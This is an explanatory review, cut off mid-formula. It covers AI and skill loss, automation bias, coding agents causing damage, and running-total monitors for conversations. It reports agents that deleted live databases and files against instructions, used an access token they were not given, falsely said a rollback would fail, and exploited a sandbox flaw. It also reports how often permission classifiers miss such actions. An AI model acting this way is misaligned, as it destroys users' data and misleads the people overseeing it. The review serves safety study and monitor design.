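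Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used and that they had to learn. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

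Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so it measured what they had just learned rather than what they would remember a month later. The study also tested a chat assistant running GPT-4o. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the same study, predicts a larger effect from coding agents, which do more of the work.

Other studies have found that AI can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better on their own, though the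 study included only six doctors. These results are compatible with the Turkish one, because the effect seems to depend on whether the learner still has to do the thinking, and with an ordinary chatbot that is up to the learner.

### Skills that fade

Experienced doctors already have the skill, so any harm to them must come from disuse. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, some of which could become cancer. The AI is an image detector that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors do not converse with it as they would with a chatbot, but it raises the same question of what happens to people's skills when they stop doing the work themselves.

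Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, they used it on some days and not on others. The study compared only procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

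A fall of six points in three months would be alarming if the AI had caused it, but a change in the patients could also explain it. The detection rate was lower even on days with the AI switched on, at 25.3% compared with the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had merely come to depend on the AI, detection would probably have held up while it was running.

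The patients had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, and the fall remained. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains, and notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI over the same months. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as a way to generate hypotheses.

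A Norwegian trial followed doctors before, during and after AI use and found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
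| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI than before it. But they had gained about 17 months of experience in the meantime, so the AI could have kept them from improving. For experienced doctors, the margin of error doesn't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

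The two studies also tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain lost skill once they stop using AI. It is equally possible that the experienced Norwegians had no loss to recover from, because the AI never improved their detection and they may have paid it little attention.

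Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their clinic introduced AI. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but the doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Loss of skill among clinicians is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning is considerably stronger.

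### Advice accepted without checking

A doctor can fail to use skills she still has. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

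Across six cases, physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, and those given faulty advice on three of the cases did so 76.1% of the time. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they were right only about 62% of the time on the other three.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better alone. That depends on how often the advice is right:

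accuracy with AI = q × c + (1 − q) × w

Here q is the share of cases with correct advice, and c and w are the doctor's accuracy when the advice is correct and when it is wrong. Suppose c is 90% and w is 62%, as in the trial, and that the doctors would be 80% accurate unaided. AI then helps on average if its advice is right in more than 64% of cases. If it is right in 90% of cases, the doctors' overall accuracy rises to 87%, but for the 10% of patients with wrong advice it falls from 80% to 62%.

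*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes the same pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were alone. There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which an algorithm could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

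Automation bias is also easier to detect than skill loss. When it does damage, a reply somewhere contains a mistake that a checker with enough medical knowledge could find. Filters miss such mistakes because they lack the knowledge or a category for them, as with the chatbot that told a woman to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. But a pupil can lose skill by copying correct answers, and checking those answers for mistakes won't reveal the harm.

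### What a transcript leaves out

Conversations contain some clues about learning. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of those programmers into six patterns of use.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
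| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

A company could use a classifier to tell many of these patterns apart and find conversations in which the user is probably learning little. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able.

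Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Among people who had the AI, those who said they used it mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who said they used it for hints solved 76%, and those who said they didn't use it solved 89%. The control group, who had no AI, solved 77%. Avoiding AI can hardly explain the non-users' 12-point advantage over the control group, who also worked without it. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated, although the groups' pretest scores were not significantly different. Lower ability or motivation may also explain some of the answer-seekers' poor result.

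The same behaviour can also mean different things in different people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. One pattern in practice records was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newcomers who reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI. These are correlations, but they fit the study's argument that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one is learning.

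Even longer chat logs would not show whether a user is losing a skill, because they record what she does with the chatbot, not what she could do without it. Suppose a junior lawyer stops asking a chatbot to explain contract clauses and asks only for finished drafts. She may have mastered the clauses or given up on understanding them, or she may be studying them at home from a book. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while controlled studies can show new skills forming, but only on a small scale.

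### Testing with the tool removed

To find out whether a tool has cost people a skill, someone has to take it away and compare them with similar people who did not use it:

effect on skill = (change in the AI group) − (change in the comparison group)

Both changes are in performance without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues measured only the change in the AI group, where detection fell by 6 points. If detection had also fallen by 4 points over the same months at clinics without AI, because the patients had changed, the AI would account for 2 points of the 6-point fall.

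A hospital group about to buy a colonoscopy AI could run the test as part of the rollout. It would draw lots to decide which doctors start now and which start in six months. During those months, the hospitals would switch off the AI for the early group on randomly chosen days and compare that group's results on those days with the results of the doctors still waiting. Booking staff would assign patients without knowing on which days the AI would be off. The hospitals would also record inspection time, which the Polish study lacked.

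By the standard formula, the test would need about 820 procedures without AI in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The real number would be higher because results from the same doctor tend to be similar, and the test would need enough doctors that two or three could not decide the outcome. Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI at different times. A delayed start has an advantage if lost skill returns slowly, because in a crossover trial, doctors who begin with AI would carry the loss into their period without it.

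A school could randomly assign classes to use an ordinary chatbot, a tutor that gives hints, or no AI for a term. All pupils would take a supervised test on paper before the term, at the end of it, and again three months later to see whether any difference lasts. The marks should count so that pupils have a reason to try. Pupils should also know in advance that they will take the tests without AI, because if it is removed suddenly, the results may reflect annoyance as well as skill.

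The comparison group needs supervision because some people will use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a warning. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. If the comparison group quietly uses AI, its results will look much like the AI group's, and the school would wrongly conclude that no skill was lost.

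None of this would reveal automation bias, because people can't defer to a tool that is switched off. Detecting it takes a second test with the tool on and a few planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial, but with practice cases instead of patients. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately.

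Personal decisions are harder to test. A man who asks a chatbot how to answer every message from his girlfriend may get kind and sensible suggestions, and there is no answer key for what he should have written. Researchers have measured how often users delegate such decisions, but a count of requests doesn't show whether a person could still decide alone. A study could ask people to stop using the chatbot for two weeks, then measure how long they put off decisions, whether they can give their own reasons, and whether they stand by their choices later. It would need a comparison group, because many people were already indecisive before they used a chatbot.

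### Is a lost skill a loss?

If a tool is always available and a skill was only a means to a result, losing the skill matters little. Few people miss being able to do long division, and a patient who wants a growth found doesn't care whether the doctor or the software saw it first. Van de Sande and colleagues make this case for medicine, comparing AI with calculators and autopilot. They call the change "skill reallocation": a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame can concentrate on reaching hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next.

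On this view, testing doctors with the tool removed measures the wrong thing, and a hospital should compare doctors with AI to doctors before AI. That comparison is fair, but the results vary, and where the tool does not improve them, there is no gain to offset even a small loss of skill. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than before. The experienced ones did not, and the Polish doctors' rate with AI was, if anything, lower than before. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. At her own hospital, the figures were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep the system.

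The argument also assumes that the tool will be available when it is needed. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this limit and consider reallocation unsafe if a hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. Absence is fairly easy to plan for, because a hospital can schedule regular days without AI, as they suggest, and keep some staff in practice.

Misleading advice is a harder problem, because people still have the tool but have lost the skill they need to notice its mistake. The programmers with AI were furthest behind the others at finding errors in code. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. This matters less when the AI is more reliable. In the earlier example, where the advice was correct in 90% of cases, suppose that doctors' accuracy on the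 remaining 10% fell from 62% to 40%. Their overall accuracy would drop only from 87% to 85%, still above the 80% they managed alone. As AI improves, there is less reason to keep every doctor able to check it, unless the remaining errors are unusually dangerous or the same system repeats them in hundreds of hospitals at once.

The calculator comparison works least well for children, because adults who rely on calculators mostly learned arithmetic first. Liu and colleagues point out that fractions and reading are steps towards algebra and critical reasoning, so a pupil who skips them loses access to later subjects before she has had a chance to choose or reject them. Constant access to a chatbot can't make up for this, because she would need some grasp of algebra to know what to ask it.

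People also value some abilities for their own sake. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to change jobs, forgive a friend or have a child may get good advice each time, but most people also want to have made these choices themselves. Not everyone feels this way about every decision, and letting a chatbot choose a phone contract harms nobody. The loss depends on which abilities the person wanted to keep. A school or hospital can list the skills it wants to preserve and test for them, but a private user has usually made no such list, and the company that runs the chatbot can't infer one from a satisfied user's messages.

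## Agents that do damage while carrying out a legitimate task

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a company's database. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test may set off a hundred of these steps without reading any of them. An agent can cause harm directly, for example by deleting a user's files, while a chatbot can harm people only through what they believe or do after reading its replies.

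Most of these actions are ordinary. Programmers delete files and change databases every day, so a filter that judges each command separately has to allow both. Whether a particular deletion is wrong depends on what the user asked for, perhaps twenty steps earlier. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action *a* overeager if

a ∉ A, and a either changes the system or reads sensitive data,

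where A is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or by implication. In one of their scenarios, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents they show deleted the backup. They also removed the rubbish, so a test of task completion would have counted these runs as successes.

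A content filter cannot determine whether an action is authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once the employer withdraws it. Qwen3Guard, which was nearly perfect at spotting escalating dialogues in Mishra and colleagues' test, allowed all 80 permitted actions and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two models that received a policy on authorisation judged all 160 correctly. Current models can therefore apply written permissions, but real tasks often come without them.

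### Three deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to an article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with it for nine days on an interface for his collection of business contacts, and then told it to freeze the code. The agent deleted the database despite that instruction and another, reported by SFist (2025), to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

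Someone following the whole record could have seen the problem when the agent first proposed changing the database during the freeze without showing Lemkin the change. A similar command might have been routine a few days earlier.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. He might have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases protect live data even when no monitor detects the agent's mistake.

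On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. bubbles.town gives the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.
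3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live storage.
4. It sent the delete command, and Railway's system ran it without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The trouble was visible before any data was lost, when the agent searched for a token that its task had not given it. Reading a file is usually harmless, and programs routinely send requests with valid tokens, so a monitor would have had to connect where the token came from with the fact that the task was supposed to stay in staging.

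PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more of the blame on Railway's missing confirmation step, its storage of backups and its tokens with broad permissions. The outage lasted 30 hours. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data.

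The third case, from September 2026, is based on a developer's own Reddit post. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) ("I broke something") reports that ten of eleven recovery jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test area containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. During the cleanup, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 it was meant to delete. It then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

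A monitor that read the request and every command might have found nothing wrong, since clearing the test area was part of the job. The junctions were the first warning sign, and only checking where they led would have revealed the danger.

Such accidents also happen outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, and its count does not show what share of agents' tasks go wrong.

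### Classifiers that read the task before allowing a step

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action, but people stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have defaulted to "auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead.

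Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without a classifier check. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It also does not see the results of earlier actions, mainly because a file or web page might contain planted instructions.

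The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about anything the first flags. If the second stage flags it too, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so adding the second stage prevents many interruptions but also lets more overeager actions through.

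In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier still did far better than people in Anthropic's comparison. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, they were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner.

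Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

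### Permission that nobody wrote down

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher miss rates. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's own checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

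The benchmark deliberately leaves the limits of each task vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request does not include this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

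| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because the checkers' verdicts can vary between rounds. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of its 24 out-of-scope actions the first time and 16 in this round. The improvement is still large, and it came without the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The added statements came from the answer key, though, and users are unlikely to state their limits so completely.

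The different test cases probably explain much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic took its 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had already recognised each one as a mistake. Most of Yang and colleagues' cases depended on a rule that neither the agent nor the checker could read. A message filter lacks information in the same way when a user asks for a diet plan without mentioning an eating disorder. A stronger classifier cannot recover a missing fact. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 cases, and it missed 82 when the researchers gave it a stronger model. An agent can stop and ask whose files it may delete. Yang and colleagues recommend this when the limits are unclear, but they did not measure how often it would interrupt people.

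Stating the limits did not fix every error. In one run, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of those 76. In 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. The rule for turning the checker's ratings into a decision let these actions through despite their poor authorisation ratings.

### Commands whose effects are not in the text

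Even a checker that knows the limits may not know what a command will do. The command "make clean" runs whatever cleanup instructions a project contains. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same command, run for the same request, deletes leftover build files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Claude Code's standard classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

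Caper, an alternative to the standard classifier in Claude Code, first runs the agent's command in an isolated container and records what changes. A model then compares these changes with the user's task and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the standard classifier, the rate of harm fell to 6.9%, and false blocks on matched safe cases fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. In a separate test, Caper's approval model blocked 61.8% of the safe cases when it was not given the record of changes. The researchers designed the dangerous tools to hide the harm they do, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary projects.

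A trial run could have exposed the deletion of 48,218 files if the container had included the files the junctions pointed to. It would have been less informative at PocketOS, where the damage happened on another company's servers. Caper cannot undo effects outside its container, so it blocks network access and reports attempted connections.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that giving a checker the output of earlier commands helps only if the checker is also told the limits of the task. With the original requests, a set of checkers had about the same miss rate with this output (62%) as without it (58%). Once the requests stated the limits, adding the output cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Telling a checker that a file belongs to a colleague is of little use unless it is also told whether the user meant to include colleagues' files.

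### How often agents overreach

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 instructions, most of them vague in some respect, with confirmation requests switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it touched the wrong object or went further than necessary. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-object errors. Signs that the agent was working on a shared or live system hardly made it less likely to act.

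Small changes to a test can greatly affect how often an agent overreaches. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the user had authorised, the overreach rate of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In their larger test, the same model overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing.

That does not make OpenHands reliably safer. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, and OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any combination, at 57.2%. The researchers steered their tests towards the situations that most often caused overreach, so 19.5% is not an estimate for ordinary work either. Agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs when they had a neutral instruction file and no gate to block them.

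Figures from monitored use are much lower. In its system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports overreach in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If each carried a 0.01% risk, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of overreach.

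The system card also describes an external test in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, and a single incident can't show how often this happens. Researchers often design tests to provoke overreach, whereas monitoring covers whatever tasks people give the model and counts only the overreach that the monitor recognises. For example, if an agent deletes a colleague's files because nobody told it not to, the monitor may record a successful cleanup.

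## Tracking risk from turn to turn and from one session to the next

A trajectory monitor adds up the scores that a per-message filter would use once and discard. Engineers have used this method, called cumulative sum (CUSUM), since the 1950s to notice when a factory machine is slowly going out of adjustment.

### A running total

The monitor needs a score x for each turn, which can come from an ordinary message classifier, and two settings. The allowance k is roughly the highest average score the developer considers normal, and h is the total that triggers the alarm. The total S starts at zero, and the monitor updates it after every turn:

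S becomes max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S reaches h

A turn that scores above k raises the total, and one below k lowers it. The total can't fall below zero, so a year of harmless chat can't mask a bad month that follows.

Suppose a man sends forty messages claiming that his colleagues are plotting against him, and each scores 0.3. A message filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them. With k = 0.2 and h = 3, each message adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the running total, which reaches h and triggers the alarm at turn 30.

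The result depends heavily on k. We can compare him with an ordinary user whose messages score 0.1 three times out of four and 0.3 otherwise, in random order.

| k | Alarm for the man, at turn | Average number of turns before a false alarm for the ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60 | practically never happens |
| 0.20 | 30 | practically never happens |
| 0.15 | 20 | about 1,200 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 60 |

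At k = 0.1, the ordinary user's total never falls, because even the mildest message scores 0.1. Someone who sends twenty messages a day would set off a false alarm about every three days, and doubling h would only lengthen the gap to six days. The developer therefore has to know quite precisely what ordinary messages score, and that may differ between a tutoring app and a companion app.

The order of the messages also matters. At k = 0.2, thirty messages in a row that score 0.3 set off the alarm, but if three messages that score 0.1 follow each of them, the total never rises above 0.1. An average over the whole conversation doesn't reflect the order of the messages. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of chatbot interfaces, found that conversations with nearly the same average intensity of a behaviour differed greatly in how that behaviour developed from turn to turn.

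Worrying replies tend to come in runs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risk factors in the conversations collected for *DelusionEval*. After a reply that reinforced the user's attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as usual to do the same. After a reply that claimed emotions, the next was 3.6 times as likely as usual to claim them too. One detection is weak evidence of psychological harm, but several in a row are more informative. Runs can also occur when a classifier repeats the same mistake, such as flagging every page of a horror story as a threat. False alarms would then come sooner than the table shows, because it assumes that an ordinary user's scores are independent.

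A stored risk total is useful even when a chatbot has access to the earlier conversation, because the total doesn't depend on the model finding the relevant passage again. In simulations of a user who gradually becomes psychotic, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* found that models differed in how late they recognised the problem and how stable that recognition was. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* reports an Anthropic finding that frontier models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came near the end of a long interaction.

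### Counts and personal baselines

The simplest total is a count of flagged messages or chats, which amounts to setting x to 0 or 1 and k to 0. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end chats that show signs of a fixation on violence. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats for that reason, OpenAI may pause the account. The complaint over Adam Raine's death also cites counts of flagged messages.

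A running count of flags never goes down, so it penalises heavy use. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in a thousand, someone who sends ten messages a day collects about four false flags a year, while someone who sends two hundred a day collects 73. A developer can let old flags expire or divide the count by the number of messages.

Another option is to give recent turns more weight. Anulum's *Intent Drift Interlock*, an open-source monitor, uses averages in which a signal loses half its weight every four turns, leaving an eighth after twelve. It triggers when its combined risk score reaches 0.6, but never before the third turn. This weighting suits a conversation that deteriorates within an hour, but the average would stay at 0.3 for the man whose messages all score 0.3.

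A monitor can also compare users with their own past. Suppose a woman normally mentions loneliness in 2 of every 100 messages, and one month she does so in 10. Ten may be unremarkable among all users, but for her the change is large compared with the usual random variation, which is about the square root of the expected count:

(10 − 2) / √2 ≈ 5.7

If her mentions instead rise by one each month, and the monitor compares each month with the last, an increase from 9 to 10 scores only 1/√9 ≈ 0.3. A fixed baseline from her first months would catch the trend but would go out of date as her life changed.

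The chatbot changes too. The 2026 audit of chatbot interfaces tested the same model endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. After an update like that, thousands of users might depart from their baselines in the same week.

### Drift measured in embeddings

Some monitors track how a conversation changes without scoring messages for harm. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts as points, with similar meanings close together. The embeddings of a conversation form a path, and the monitor measures its shape.

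Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, tested this on about 2,100 conversations in which people used an assistant for tasks such as troubleshooting and brainstorming. Each person stated a goal and afterwards rated their satisfaction. If d is the distance between two embeddings, G the stated goal, Tᵢ the i-th turn and Mᵢ the model's reply in it, three of the measures are:

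- drift from the goal: d(average of all turns, G)
- volatility: the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁)
- trend in goal adherence: the slope of d(Mᵢ, G) as i increases

Gooding and Grefenstette trained a model on these and similar measures, including the timing and number of turns. Given two conversations with different ratings, it picked the more satisfying one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A language model that read the full transcripts was right 70% of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80% of the time. The measures therefore contain information that the language model did not extract from the text.

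That information concerns satisfaction, though, and a man who has been falsely convinced that he has revolutionised mathematics may be very satisfied. The right amount of drift also depends on the task, so a single threshold would not suit both troubleshooting and brainstorming. In troubleshooting, straying from the goal was strongly related to satisfaction, while in brainstorming people could be happy with a long and indirect path.

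Tests can also overstate how well embedding methods work. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) trained classifiers to separate successful from failed jailbreaks in 7,525 simulated attacks. The classifiers scored 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average, so the classifiers could mostly rely on conversation length. When the comparison used only the first six turns of the longer conversations, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of alarms were correct, compared with 22% for random alarms.

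All of these conversations were attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would treat harmless ones. The length problem could be just as serious for cooperative use. A detector trained on long delusional conversations and short ordinary ones might learn only to flag long conversations, including a student's exam revision.

*HoloAegis* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a fast and a slow running average of the conversation's embeddings and raises an alert when they move apart. It detects sudden turns well but misses a steady drift that is slow enough, because the gap between the averages depends on the drift's speed, not on how long it lasts. For example, if the fast average lags about 5 turns behind the conversation and the slow one about 50, a steady drift keeps them about 45 turns' worth of movement apart, whether it has lasted a week or a year.

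#### Does the model keep drifting?

A company that runs its own model can also look for drift in the model's internal activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far three open models moved away from their usual assistant persona. Coding conversations generally stayed stable, while drift appeared most often in philosophical and therapy-like conversations. People can have those conversations without trying to attack the model, so drift can also occur in ordinary use.

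Researchers disagree about whether such changes keep growing. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that drift can slow down but not reverse while a conversation continues, because a correction leaves the earlier text in place for the model to draw on. *Drift No More* (2025) instead found that a model's divergence from a reference model fluctuated around a limited level. It describes this divergence, D, as

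Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

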